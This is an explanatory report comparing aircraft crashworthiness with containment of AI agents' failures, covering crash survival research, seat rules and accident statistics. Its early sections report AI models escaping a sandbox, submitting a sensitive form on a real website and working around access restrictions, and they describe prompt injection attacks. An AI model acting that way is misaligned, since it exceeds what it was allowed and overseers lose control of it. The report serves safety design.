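# Designing AI agents for survivable failure: what aircraft crashworthiness teaches about containment and prevention

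## What are crashworthiness and containment?

The two ways to prevent deaths in air travel are to prevent accidents and to protect the people on board when accidents happen anyway. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, drew this distinction in *Survivability of Accidents Involving Part 121 U.S. Air Carrier Operations* (2001), a review of eighteen years of US airline accidents. A falling accident rate is a sign that prevention is working, while protection is measured by the share of occupants who survive accidents. In the accidents reviewed, that share was nearly 96 percent, though most of them never put anyone's life at risk.

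Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, now divides the risk of its own products in much the same way. Many of these products are AI agents, which are AI models with tools that let them act, for example by running code, changing data or sending messages. *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. It reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as models become more capable and people give them more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but by May 2026 that access was routine.

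### Surviving a crash

Crashworthiness is a vehicle's ability to protect its occupants in a crash. Seats, belts, cabin strength and exit design all contribute to it, but they don't make a crash less likely.

No protection works in every crash, so investigators need a way to identify the crashes in which it should have worked. The NTSB calls an accident survivable if the forces that reach the occupants through their seats and restraints stay within what a human body can tolerate, and the structure around them holds together well enough to leave a livable space throughout the crash. This definition does not depend on who survives. People die in survivable accidents, from the impact or from the fire afterwards, and better protection has the best chance of preventing those deaths.

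Whether a crash counts as survivable depends on the definition. The European Transport Safety Council counted an accident as "technically survivable" if at least one occupant lived. By that test, the airliner crash at Romulus, Michigan, in August 1987 would count as survivable, because one of the 155 people aboard lived. The NTSB classed the same crash as not survivable because of the impact forces. Both tests sort crashes into two kinds, although the chance of death rises gradually with the violence of the crash.

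The idea that engineers could make crashes more survivable owes a great deal to Hugh De Haven, nicknamed the "father of crashworthiness research", according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Hugh DeHaven*. In 1917, while training as a military pilot, De Haven was the only survivor of a mid-air collision. According to Ramsey's *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)* (2015), people at the time believed that aircraft accidents were not survivable and that anyone who lived through one had been lucky. De Haven spent the rest of his service collecting the bodies of casualties, and he kept seeing causes of injury that he thought engineers could have removed with enough crash data.

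De Haven returned to the problem in 1935, after he saw a car accident that badly injured the driver's face. He dropped eggs onto foam from a height of ten feet, studied the head injuries of hospital patients who had fallen, and used newspaper clippings to find people who had survived very long falls. In one case that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader retells (Nader, in *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*), a man fell from a 175-foot smokestack onto a pile of loose rubble, spent a day in hospital and went back to work. De Haven estimated that the man landed with a force of just under 25,000 pounds.

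Stopping distance explains much of this. A body that slows at a constant rate has a deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, where *v* is its speed at impact and *d* is the distance it takes to stop. De Haven worked out that if a surface gives way by five or six inches, a head striking it at 50 miles an hour suffers less force than the head of someone who slips and hits ice. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a deceleration of about 170 times gravity for a stop from 50 miles an hour in six inches, and about 360 times gravity for a head that hits ice at 15 miles an hour and stops within, say, a quarter of an inch.

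De Haven published his analysis of eight falls in 1942. He concluded that the body can briefly tolerate about 200 times the force of gravity when the force acts across its length, and that structures which soften the impact and spread the pressure could make crashes much easier to survive. Eight survivors are weak evidence for the 200 figure, because the clippings could not show how many people had died under the same forces. But the cases did undermine the belief that survival was luck, since the surface a person landed on clearly made a difference.

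The paper led to the Crash Injury Research project at Cornell University's medical center, which De Haven directed from 1942 to 1954. In 1941, New York's chief medical examiner had objected that nobody could generalize about injuries from one person to the next because no two humans are alike. To answer this objection, the project collected crash reports on a standard form until it had enough to analyze. According to Ramsey, the project's innovations included padded dashboards, better harnesses and seats that absorb force.

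A padded panel protects a pilot's head whether an engine failed, the pilot misjudged the landing or another aircraft got in the way. De Haven could make crashes less deadly without knowing why aircraft crash, and this seems the most useful feature of crashworthiness for AI agents.

### When an agent fails

An agent acts through tool calls. Each is one action it requests through a tool, such as editing a file, querying a database or sending an email. One task may take a single call or many hundreds.

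Anthropic's engineers sort agent failures by their source. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness, such as running a destructive command the person doesn't understand. In model misbehavior, the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. In an outside attack, someone else manipulates the agent through the tools, files or networks it uses. One common attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them as if they were part of its task.

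Anthropic has found that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down, so their misbehavior is not necessarily less dangerous. Some Claude models have broken out of a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach, to finish the task they had been given. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes more cases, including some in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and others in which it worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact.

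The causes can also combine. An attacker can send an employee a friendly request to paste some text into an agent, which then receives the attacker's instructions from a legitimate user. Defenses that look for suspicious web pages or malicious employees will miss this.

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Severity is how much damage a particular failure does. An agent that could delete a company's customer records but only misnames a file has a large blast radius, but its failure has low severity. Anthropic considered the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too large to ship the model in April 2026.

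Containment is any measure that limits the severity of a failure, whatever its cause. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for boundaries on what an agent can reach. For example, a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it, regardless of anyone's intent. The broader definition also covers an operator stopping an agent halfway through deleting a database, or restoring the database from last night's copy, because both limit the damage.

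*Helicopter Crashworthiness* (Fox, 1989) distinguishes three levels of safety design: preventing an emergency, minimizing its effects, and minimizing injuries in a crash. A second engine belongs to the second level because it doesn't prevent the first engine from failing but may let the aircraft land safely if it does. Software seldom has a clear moment of impact to separate the second level from the third, so containment for agents covers both.

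### What agents are trusted to do

The damage agents can do depends on what people let them do, and surveys from 2026 disagree about how much that is. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 70 percent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change the live systems a business runs on without anyone checking its work. Only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

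A larger survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue points the same way. More than half said that their AI systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. These were managers describing what they believed their teams were running, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. The survey also covered chatbots and prediction software, so it is weaker evidence about agents in particular.

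Other firms are more cautious, and some have become more so. In July 2026, 75 percent of surveyed companies with autonomous agents either let some production changes through with only automated checks or were preparing to do so within a year. By August the figure had fallen to 56 percent, according to Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. Outside the technology business, many agents cannot change anything. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that 90 percent of retailers, 85 percent of construction firms and every wholesaler surveyed limit agents to looking things up.

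The AI companies themselves are at the other extreme. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees in August 2026. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week just to read everything their agents wrote. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day a human researcher works. Nobody can check every action at that volume.

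Most single actions by AI agents are harmless, or at least they were at the start of the year. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls made by Anthropic customers' agents. About half were for software engineering. Some 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible. These figures rely on Claude's classification of the calls. Anthropic also looked at each call in isolation, so the figures don't measure the combined effect of a long series of small steps.

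### Expected harm

A simple formula ties these quantities together:

**Expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average severity**

The failure rate is the chance that a task goes wrong in a way that could do damage. Suppose a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a month, one task in 1,000 fails, and the average failure costs $2,000. The company should expect ten failures and $20,000 of harm a month.

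Now suppose better training halves the failure rate. Five failures at $2,000 each cost $10,000. If the company instead restricts the agents' access so that the average failure does half as much damage, it has ten failures at $1,000 each, which also cost $10,000. Doing both reduces the harm to $5,000.

Halving either factor in the formula has the same effect on the result, so the formula alone can't show whether prevention or containment matters more. A case for favoring one has to rest on something else, such as what each halving costs or how sure the company can be that it happened. The average also leaves out how the damage is spread across failures. Ten failures at $2,000 each come to the same total as nine harmless failures and one that costs $20,000, but with larger sums that difference can decide whether a company stays in business.

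The number of tasks also changes. In 2001 the NTSB warned that if the accident rate stayed the same, accidents would increase in proportion to air traffic. If an agent's failure rate halves and its owner then gives it twice as many tasks, the expected harm is unchanged. Greater use can offset the gains from containment in the same way, because people are more willing to give work to an agent that cannot do much damage. Anthropic presents this wider use as an advantage of containment, since a company can use an agent that only reads a database far more widely than one that can change live data.

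This report tests the claim that containing AI agents' failures matters more than making them rarer. Aviation is a good place to start because it has pursued both aims for decades and recorded the results. Whether its experience applies to agents depends on how closely damage to files, payments and private data resembles injury to a human body.

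## How are aircraft built so that people survive a crash?

In the 1950s Hugh De Haven published four rules for surviving an accident, borrowed from packaging engineers. The box should not burst or collapse. Its walls should bend and absorb the blow instead of shattering. Packing inside the box should keep the contents from moving, and whatever holds them should press on their strongest parts. Crash investigators now use a longer checklist called CREEP, short for container, restraint, environment, energy absorption and post-crash factors. *Redefining Creep* (Knott, 2020) matches container, restraint and energy absorption to De Haven's rules.

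Each element covers a different way a crash can kill someone. An accident is fully survivable under CREEP only if all five stay within what a body can tolerate. A cabin that keeps its shape is little help to a passenger whose seat tears loose from the floor. This standard is stricter than the NTSB's definition, which leaves out fire. A crash in which everyone survives the impact and then dies in the smoke is survivable by the NTSB's definition but not under CREEP.

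### Holding the cabin and its occupants in place

The container is the shell around the people on board, made up of the cabin's frames, floor and skin. It is meant to preserve enough space for them to survive. When it fails, the structure crushes people or something pierces the cabin and hits them.

Survival depends a lot on where the heavy parts are. On some early aircraft the engine sat behind the pilot, and in a crash it broke off its mounts and kept moving forward, toward the pilot. Designers removed that danger by putting the engine in front. A high wing poses a similar danger because it puts fuel and sometimes engines above the cabin, so designers may strengthen the roof or make the wing break away. Helicopters carry their engines, gearbox and rotor overhead, and some have a deflector ahead of the cockpit in case the rotor blades swing down into it. The shape of the nose also matters,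 because a nose that digs into the ground stops the aircraft more abruptly than one that slides.

Restraint keeps people in place inside the container. The belt is attached to the seat, the seat to the floor, and the floor to the main structure. If any of these connections breaks, the occupant is thrown loose. According to figures that Knott cites, blows from hard objects, mostly to the head and chest, caused 88 percent of the deaths in 74 fatal civilian helicopter accidents between 1993 and 1999.

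A belt can also injure the person it holds. It has to lie across the bones of the pelvis and the collarbones, because soft tissue tears under crash loads. De Haven ruptured his liver, gallbladder and pancreas in a 1917 accident, and he blamed his safety belt. Knott thinks the belt probably slid up over his abdomen.

A harness with two shoulder straps and a lap belt roughly halves the distance the head travels in a crash, compared with a lap belt alone. Airline passengers usually get only the lap belt, which leaves the head and upper body free to swing forward.

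That makes the third element, environment, especially important in an airliner. It covers everything a strapped-in person might hit, such as a seat back, tray table or control column. Designers can move these objects out of reach, pad them or make them give way. Investigators also look at the air in the cabin, because smoke from burning insulation or panels can knock people out before they can escape.

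### Stopping over a longer distance

Energy absorption reduces the force on people in a crash by making the aircraft stop over a longer distance. As in De Haven's falls, the average deceleration is *v*²/2*d*, where *v* is the speed at impact and *d* is the stopping distance. At 13.4 meters per second, or about 30 miles an hour, an aircraft that stops over 1.1 meters decelerates at an average of about 8 g (eight times the acceleration of gravity), while one that stops over 0.1 meters decelerates at about 92 g.

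According to the figures Knott collects, a healthy young adult can tolerate about 45 g for a tenth of a second when the load throws the body forward against its straps. The limit is about 20 g when the load compresses the spine, and only 9 g when it comes from the side. Older people tolerate less because their bones are weaker. Between 80 and 100 g, the aorta, the main artery from the heart, can tear completely. The longer stop is therefore well within tolerance if the restraints hold, while the shorter one may be fatal at the same speed.

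An aircraft that hits twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop at the same deceleration, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Forward speed is easier to lose than downward speed, because an aircraft can slide a long way on flat ground but has very little space between the cabin floor and the ground. The landing gear, belly and seat have to collapse in a controlled way within that space. Soft soil or snow adds some stopping distance, while concrete and rock add almost none.

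### What a seat has to withstand

Sections 25.561 and 25.562 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations turn these principles into tests for airliner seats.

Section 25.561 requires the structure to give each occupant "every reasonable chance of escaping serious injury in a minor ...". The structure must withstand each of these loads separately: 9 g forward, 6 g downward, 3 g upward, 1.5 g rearward, and a sideways load of 3 g for the airframe and 4 g for the seats. Section 25.562, which dates from 1988, adds two dynamic tests, in which the load arrives as a sudden pulse while a 170-pound dummy sits upright in the seat.

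| | Forward test | Downward test |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change in speed | 44 ft/s (13.4 m/s) | 35 ft/s (10.7 m/s) |
| Minimum peak deceleration at the floor | 16 g | 14 g |
| Time allowed to reach the peak | 0.09 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Position of the aircraft | Turned 10 degrees to one side | Tilted 30 degrees nose-down |

The 16 g in the forward test is the peak deceleration. If the deceleration rises steadily to that peak and falls at the same rate, it averages 8 g and the floor travels about 1.1 meters before stopping, as in the gentler case worked out above. The testers also twist the floor fittings out of line by at least 10 degrees, because floors buckle in real crashes and this may tear loose a seat that would have held on a flat floor.

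Passing depends on what happens to the dummy as well as the seat:

- The load on the lower spine must not exceed 1,500 pounds.
- The load along each thigh bone must not exceed 2,250 pounds where the legs can hit something.
- The lap belt must stay on the pelvis.
- The seat must stay attached at every point, although it may bend.
- The seat must not bend so far that it slows people leaving the aircraft.
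- A head that can hit something must score no more than 1,000 on the Head Injury Criterion.

The head injury score is the head's average acceleration raised to the power of 2.5 and multiplied by the duration in seconds, over whichever interval gives the highest result. A steady 100 g for a hundredth of a second scores 1,000. A steady 50 g for twice as long scores about 350, although the head loses the same amount of speed. Padding that spreads a blow over time therefore lowers the score. The score doesn't measure twisting of the head, which can also injure the brain, and results from a single size of dummy are a poor guide to how children or frail passengers would fare.

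The European rules, in EASA's *CS 25.561 General*, use the same speeds, loads and injury limits. EASA is the European Union's aviation safety regulator.

### Getting out

The last element of CREEP, post-crash factors, covers everything that can kill people after the aircraft stops. Fire is among the most important. An impact can split fuel tanks and turn the fuel into a mist that ignites on hot metal or a broken wire. According to Knott, people in a large aircraft may have as little as 50 seconds before fire engulfs the cabin, and a severe fire may leave them able to act for only seven seconds.

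Smoke can be as dangerous as flames. Burning cabin materials give off carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide, and hydrogen cyanide is hazardous at about a fifteenth of the concentration of carbon monoxide. In August 1985, an engine ruptured on a British Airtours Boeing 737 during takeoff at Manchester, England, and a piece of it punctured a fuel tank in the wing. The pilots stopped the aircraft on the ground without any serious impact, but 55 of the 137 people aboard died, most from breathing smoke.

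Under section 25.803, the manufacturer of an aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats must also show in an evacuation test that a full load of passengers and crew can reach the ground within 90 seconds. Appendix J to the same rules requires the test to take place in the dark, with no more than half of the exits in use and with bags and blankets scattered in the aisles. At least 35 percent of the passengers must be over 50.

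The volunteers do not face smoke, injuries or real fear. People also have only 50 seconds to escape some fires, so an aircraft that passes the 90-second test can still burn too fast for everyone to get out. Other rules are meant to give people more time. In larger airliners, for example, insulation in the lower half of the fuselage has to keep out a fuel fire for at least four minutes in a burner test.

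Protection against one danger can make another worse. Many helicopters have seats that slide downward on their frames in a crash, which protects the spine. But a helicopter that comes down in water tends to roll over and sink, because its engines and rotor make it top-heavy. In an underwater escape trainer, people took longer to get out when their seats had slid down.

### Keeping hazards away from the seats

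The most dangerous things on an aircraft are its fuel, its engines and anything heavy that can break loose. Designers try to arrange these so that when one fails, the damage does not reach the people on board.

If a landing gear strut hits an obstacle, it can be driven up into the wing and split a fuel tank. The eCFR's *§ 25.721 General* requires that gear broken by overload be unlikely to spill enough fuel to create a fire hazard. Many designs meet this by making the gear snap off cleanly at a chosen point. The same requirement applies to the mounts of any engine likely to touch the ground. In 2014 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, extended the landing gear rule to nose wheels and to blows from the side (Federal Register, 2014).

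Under section 25.561, heavy equipment and cargo in the cabin should be placed where, if they break loose, they are unlikely to hit anyone, pierce a fuel tank or block an exit. Where that is impractical, they need restraints that hold under the same loads as the seats, up to 9 g forward. Fittings that crews often remove and replace should be a third stronger to allow for wear.

Restraints on cargo can prevent a crash as well as protect people during one. In 2013 a military vehicle broke loose inside a National Airlines Boeing 747 freighter as the plane took off from Bagram, Afghanistan. The vehicle damaged the flight controls, and the plane crashed, killing all seven people aboard.

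Fire barriers are another form of separation. A fireproof wall must isolate each engine from the rest of the aircraft, and a fuel tank inside the fuselage must sit where it is unlikely to scrape along the ground.

Even with these measures, airliner passengers sit close to the hazards. They are beside wings full of fuel, and often above another tank under the floor. The engines are a few meters from the nearest windows. Moving the fuel and engines much farther away would require a different kind of aircraft, so the rules aim to reduce the danger that a failure poses to people near it.

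The discs inside a jet engine spin with so much energy that no practical casing can hold a large piece if one bursts. 14 CFR 25.903 therefore requires designers to "minimize the hazards to the airplane" when this happens. 14 CFR 25.901 exempts burst discs from the general rule that a failure that could cause a catastrophe must be extremely improbable. The FAA explains how to comply in *Design Considerations for Minimizing Hazards caused by Uncontained Turbine Engine* (1997). Designers can route control lines away from likely fragment paths, separate duplicate systems so that one piece cannot cut both, and shield what they cannot move. Once they have taken every practical precaution, the guidance allows up to a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe if a third of a disc breaks free.

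On July 6, 1996, a Delta Air Lines MD-88 was starting its takeoff at Pensacola, Florida, when the hub of the left engine's front fan broke apart. The MD-88's engines are mounted on either side of the rear fuselage, and debris entered the cabin and killed the passengers in seats 37A and 37C, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The pilots stopped about 1,400 feet down the runway. Of the 144 people aboard, 142 survived, two of them with serious injuries.

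Prevention had failed twice before that flight. The NTSB (1996) traced the fracture to a fatigue crack that began where drilling had altered the metal during manufacture. Nobody noticed the flaw at the factory, and Delta's inspectors later missed the crack, although their method could have detected it. Who died then depended largely on where people sat in relation to the engine. The aircraft's layout limited the number of people in danger, but it did not protect the two passengers in the path of the debris.

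Pensacola is also one of Knott's main examples of what CREEP leaves out. In *A Fresh Look at Aviation Mishap Survivability*, Knott argues that the checklist assumes an aircraft has hit the ground, although people also die in accidents without an impact. In April 2018, an engine failed on Southwest Airlines Flight 1380 and pieces of it struck the fuselage. The cabin lost pressure and one passenger died, but the aircraft landed safely. The crew of the space shuttle *Columbia* suffered fatal injuries long before any wreckage reached the ground. Knott proposes that the checklist include escape systems such as ejection seats, that "post-event" replace "post-crash", and that investigators apply each element to the whole flight.

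The criticism of the checklist is fair. It applies less well to aircraft design, because the engine-fragment rules already cover a danger that can arise without a crash. But a checklist affects what investigators look for, so one that starts with an impact could lead them to overlook other ways people get hurt. The problem is more severe in software, because an AI agent can leak private data while every system it touches keeps running normally.

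### What Army helicopters showed

Some of the best evidence that these features work together comes from US Army helicopters. In accidents between 1980 and 1985, 136 of the 1,060 people aboard died and another 475 had significant injuries. The Army had already published its first crash protection design guide in 1967. A later edition, Simula Inc.'s *Aircraft Crash Survival Design Guide* (1989), based its impact conditions on military accident records. It treats the landing gear, airframe, seats and fuel system as one system for managing the energy of a crash.

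The UH-60 Black Hawk and the AH-64 Apache, developed in the 1970s, were the Army's first helicopters designed from the start for crash survival. A central case in the Army's standard is a vertical impact at 42 feet per second, or 12.8 meters per second, with the helicopter roughly level. Bringing a person to rest from that speed at an average of 15 g takes a little over half a meter. No single part can easily provide that much stopping distance, so the landing gear gives way first, then the belly crushes and the seat slides down.

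In crashes with similar impact conditions, people in the older helicopters were significantly more likely to die than people in the new ones. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of overall death rates, because the new helicopters might have had gentler crashes. A statistical model also predicted that deaths would rise step by step if the Army lowered the vertical speed in its standard. Knott reports that crash-resistant fuel systems greatly reduced fires after military helicopter crashes, although airliners and private aeroplanes rarely have these systems.

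Crashes of the Army's Black Hawk ambulances have also killed or seriously injured a smaller share of the people aboard than crashes of civilian air ambulances, which have less crash protection. This comparison is less convincing because military and civilian crews differ in equipment, training and missions.

### The design envelope

Each of these protections is designed to withstand a limited range of crashes, called its design envelope. For an airliner seat, the 16 g and 14 g tests define much of that envelope. A seat may hold in a worse crash, but this isn't guaranteed.

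Some crashes are unsurvivable however the aircraft is built, because it stops in too short a distance. An airliner cruising at 250 meters per second would need about 400 meters to stop at an average of 8 g. If it flies into a mountain, it has at most its own length to crumple, and no belt or seat can make up the difference. At a landing speed of 70 meters per second, the same deceleration takes about 31 meters, and a slide along a runway provides more than enough room.

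Weight also limits the envelope. Stronger floors, longer seat travel and tougher tanks all add weight that an aircraft carries on every flight. Burrows (1992), in *Proposed Revisions to MIL-STD-1290 Rotary Wing Aircraft Crash Resistance*, noted that the Army applied the same crash criteria to helicopters of every size, so small helicopters had to devote an unacceptable share of their empty weight to crash protection. Small cabins also have less room for a seat to slide down.

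The envelope therefore depends on the vehicle and its likely crashes. Under the eCFR's *Emergency Landing Conditions*, large civilian helicopters must restrain their occupants against 20 g downward and 16 g forward, compared with 6 g downward and 9 g forward for airliners. The difference makes sense because a helicopter in trouble often comes down steeply, while an airliner usually has a lot of forward speed. These loads are for the basic structural rule, which is separate from the dynamic seat tests.

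Different parts of the same aircraft can have different envelopes. The downward seat test uses a speed of 35 feet per second, but the rule on fuel spills in a wheels-up landing assumes a controlled descent onto a paved runway at only 5 feet per second. A vertical impact at 35 feet per second has 49 times as much energy. Tanks may well survive more than the fuel-spill rule requires, and other rules also protect them. Still, a seat could protect its occupant in a crash that splits the tanks, and the occupant would then have to escape a fire.

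An envelope can also be too narrow because it assumes a particular angle of impact. Sliding seats and collapsing landing gear work best when a helicopter drops almost straight down and lands nearly level. After analyzing Army accidents, the *AATD Helicopter Mishap Analysis* recommended that designers reconsider protection that works only in that kind of crash. A helicopter may hit the ground on its side at a speed it was designed to withstand and still get little benefit from the half meter of crushing space beneath the seats. Limits on an AI agent have the same problem, since they may contain the failures the designer anticipated but not damage that occurs in another way.

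## Did aviation save more lives by surviving crashes or by preventing them?

Prevention has probably saved more lives since the 1980s, although people's chances of surviving a bad crash have improved too. The two effects are hard to separate in the records because both reduce deaths.

### Two survival rates

From 1983 to 2000, US airlines had 568 accidents with 53,487 people aboard, and 95.7 percent of them survived. The NTSB wanted the public to know this, partly because passengers who think they can't survive a crash may ignore safety briefings. More than two-thirds of passengers never look at the safety card.

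But the figure is a misleading measure of crashworthiness. Under US rules, an accident is any event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. Turbulence that throws a flight attendant against the ceiling can count, and so can a collision between two aircraft taxiing to the gate. Everyone who lives through such an event counts as a survivor, so these events raise the survival rate even when nobody's life was in danger.

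The NTSB therefore looked separately at 26 serious accidents. These were passenger flights with a fire, at least one death or serious injury, and an aircraft that was destroyed or substantially damaged. Of the 2,739 people aboard, 1,524 survived, or 55.6 percent. Even that average describes few of the accidents. More than 80 percent survived in 12 of them, fewer than 20 percent survived in nine, and only five fell in between.

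### The most that better protection could have done

The 26 serious accidents killed 1,215 people, which is the 2,739 aboard less the 1,524 survivors. (One of the NTSB's tables prints a total of 1,147, but its rows add up to 1,215.)

Investigators judged seven of the accidents unsurvivable. They included TWA flight 800, which broke up in the air off Long Island in July 1996, and ValuJet flight 592, which crashed in the Florida Everglades two months earlier after a fire on board. These seven killed 750 people. The other 19 accidents killed 465 people, of whom 306 died from the impact, 131 from fire or smoke, and 28 from other causes such as drowning.

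Perfect protection in every survivable accident could therefore have saved at most 465 of the 1,215 people, or 38 percent. Only preventing the accidents could have saved the other 62 percent.

The true limit was probably lower, because parts of an aircraft can be unsurvivable even in a survivable accident. More than a quarter of the 465 deaths came from one crash, at Dallas/Fort Worth in August 1985, when a Delta Lockheed L-1011 flew into a violent downdraft near the runway. The aircraft struck water tanks that destroyed the cockpit and the first 12 rows of seats (FAA, *Trends in Accidents and Fatalities in Large Transport Aircraft*, 2010), and nothing could have saved the people sitting there.

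The 26 accidents also account for only about half of the 2,280 deaths aboard US airline flights in those years. They exclude crashes without a fire, cargo flights, and crashes that other countries investigated. But a wider count gives a similar result. The entries for 1983 to 2000 in the NTSB's *Accidents Involving Passenger Fatalities* add up to 2,091 passenger deaths, of which 1,332 (64 percent) were in 13 accidents that no passenger survived. The European Transport Safety Council estimated in 1996 that 600 of the world's 1,500 yearly airline accident deaths, or 40 percent, happened in survivable accidents, although it used a looser definition of survivable and called its figures best estimates.

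All of these counts cover deaths that still occurred after decades of work on crash protection. They don't include the people that belts, seats and exits had already saved, some of whom are among the 1,524 survivors.

### What changed after 2000

In 2020 the NTSB extended its review to 2017. US airlines flew about 310 million hours from 2001 to 2017, compared with 225 million from 1983 to 2000, but about a quarter as many people died, according to AVweb's *NTSB: Part 121 Fatality Rates Down*. The first two rows below come from the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020), and the third is their product.

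| | 1983–2000 | 2001–2017 | Later figure as a fraction of the earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 0.251 | 0.181 | 0.72 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 12.5% | 4.1% | 0.33 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.24 |

The NTSB's published rates for fatal accidents are slightly lower, at 0.030 and 0.006, apparently because they exclude deliberate acts such as the hijackings of September 11, 2001.

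Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, which lets us compare how much each contributed. The natural logarithm of 0.72 is −0.33 and that of 0.33 is −1.11, for a total of −1.44. The second is 77 percent of the total, so by this measure about three quarters of the improvement came from accidents becoming less likely to kill anyone.

Crashworthiness does not necessarily deserve the credit for that share, because preventing the deadliest kinds of accident also lowers the proportion of accidents that are fatal. Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents, of which 88 are minor and 12 are flights into mountains that kill everyone aboard. A new warning system then prevents nine of the 12, leaving 91 accidents, three of them fatal. The number of accidents falls by only 9 percent, while the fatal share drops from 12 percent to 3.3 percent. By the same calculation, the drop in the fatal share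 accounts for 93 percent of the improvement, even though all of the improvement came from preventing accidents.

Airlines were working on this kind of prevention. A joint FAA and industry program aimed to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 percent by 2007 through measures that included terrain warning systems and steadier descents toward the runway.

A better test looks only at serious accidents, where protection can matter. The NTSB's update covers 35 accidents that fit the earlier definition, including the original 26, which leaves nine for 2001 to 2017. The rate of serious accidents fell 75 percent, from 1.16 to 0.29 per ten million flight hours. Roughly two-thirds of the people aboard in the later nine survived, compared with 56 percent before, so the chance of dying in a serious accident fell by only about a quarter. On a logarithmic split, the drop in serious accidents accounts for more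 than four fifths of the combined improvement.

However, nine accidents is a small sample. More than 80 percent of the people aboard survived in four of them, and fewer than 20 percent did in the other five. One more large aircraft lost with everyone aboard would have erased the gain in survival. The definition also requires a fire, so an accident can go uncounted because the fuel tank held together. Some of the apparent prevention may therefore be better protection.

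The NTSB's list of passenger deaths offers some support for that. From 1983 to 2000, 22 accidents killed some of the passengers and 13 killed all of them. From 2001 to 2009, excluding the four hijacked aircraft, one accident killed some of the passengers and five killed all of them. Partly fatal accidents fell from more than one a year to one in nine years, a much steeper drop than for accidents that killed every passenger. Better protection would produce this pattern by turning partly fatal crashes into ones that everyone survives, but so would preventing accidents on and around runways, where people often have a chance to get out.

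### Forty years of crashes worldwide

The clearest evidence that crashes became easier to survive comes from a 2010 study that the FAA and Transport Canada commissioned, covering 1,036 accidents to Western-built airliners between 1968 and 2007. The researchers counted only accidents in which someone died or the aircraft was destroyed, so turbulence and taxiing collisions could not inflate the survival rate as they did in the NTSB's overall figure. With a few exceptions, they called an accident survivable if at least one person lived.

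In these survivable accidents, the chance of dying fell from about 30 percent to about 15 percent. The method may understate the improvement. If better seats save twenty people in a crash that would once have killed everyone, that crash now counts as survivable, and its very high death rate raises the group's average.

Over the same period, deaths per million flights in all accidents fell by a factor of four to five. Better survival can explain only part of this. Suppose half of all deaths at the start of the period happened in survivable accidents. Halving the risk of death in those accidents would leave the overall death rate at 75 percent of its old level, but the actual rate fell to between 20 and 25 percent. The rest of the drop came from fewer accidents per flight and from a rise in the share of accidents with survivors. That rise could again reflect either better protection or the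 prevention of the worst crashes.

Deaths from fire seem to have fallen more than deaths from impact. The researchers were cautious about this because in 157 accidents they did not know the cause of every death and had to assign some causes at random.

### What the equipment was worth

Estimates of the lives saved by individual pieces of equipment tend to be modest. The most detailed estimate is for the 16 g seat, which replaced seats that only had to withstand a steady forward load of 9 g.

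The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *A Benefit Analysis for Aircraft 16G Dynamic Seats* (2005) examined 25 crashes from 1984 to 1998. Where the records allowed, the analysts used each passenger's injuries and age, and whether the seat had come loose, to estimate the chance that a stronger seat would have changed the outcome. They then estimated how many of those spared by a stronger seat would have died from fire anyway.

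They concluded that the seats would have prevented 45 deaths and 40 serious injuries on US airlines over those 15 years. By the NTSB's count, 2,163 people died aboard US airline flights in the same period, so the seats would have prevented about 2 percent of the deaths.

That estimate depends heavily on scaling. The analysts found that the seats could have saved 56 lives worldwide in the crashes they examined. They multiplied this by 5.37 to allow for crashes with too little data, then took 15.2 percent of the result, the share they attributed to US airlines. The estimate also measures only the gain from 9 g to 16 g seats, so it leaves out the people the older seats already protected.

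Still, there are good reasons for the number to be small. In a mild crash the older seats hold, so the new ones mainly make head injuries less severe. In a very violent crash the floor breaks up and takes the seats with it. The crashes in between are still violent enough that a severe fire often follows, and a passenger who survives the impact may not get out. The largest saving in the analysis, 17 lives, was in the January 1990 crash at Cove Neck, New York, where the Boeing 707 did not burn because it had run out of fuel.

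Fire protection and impact protection therefore make each other more valuable. According to the FAA's *Improvements to Aircraft Survivability* (2022), airlines replaced 650,000 seat cushions after a 1984 flammability rule, and in tests the new cushions gave people 40 to 60 more seconds to leave. Lights near the floor could speed up evacuation through heavy smoke by 20 percent, and wider passages to the exits over the wings let people get through them about 14 percent faster.

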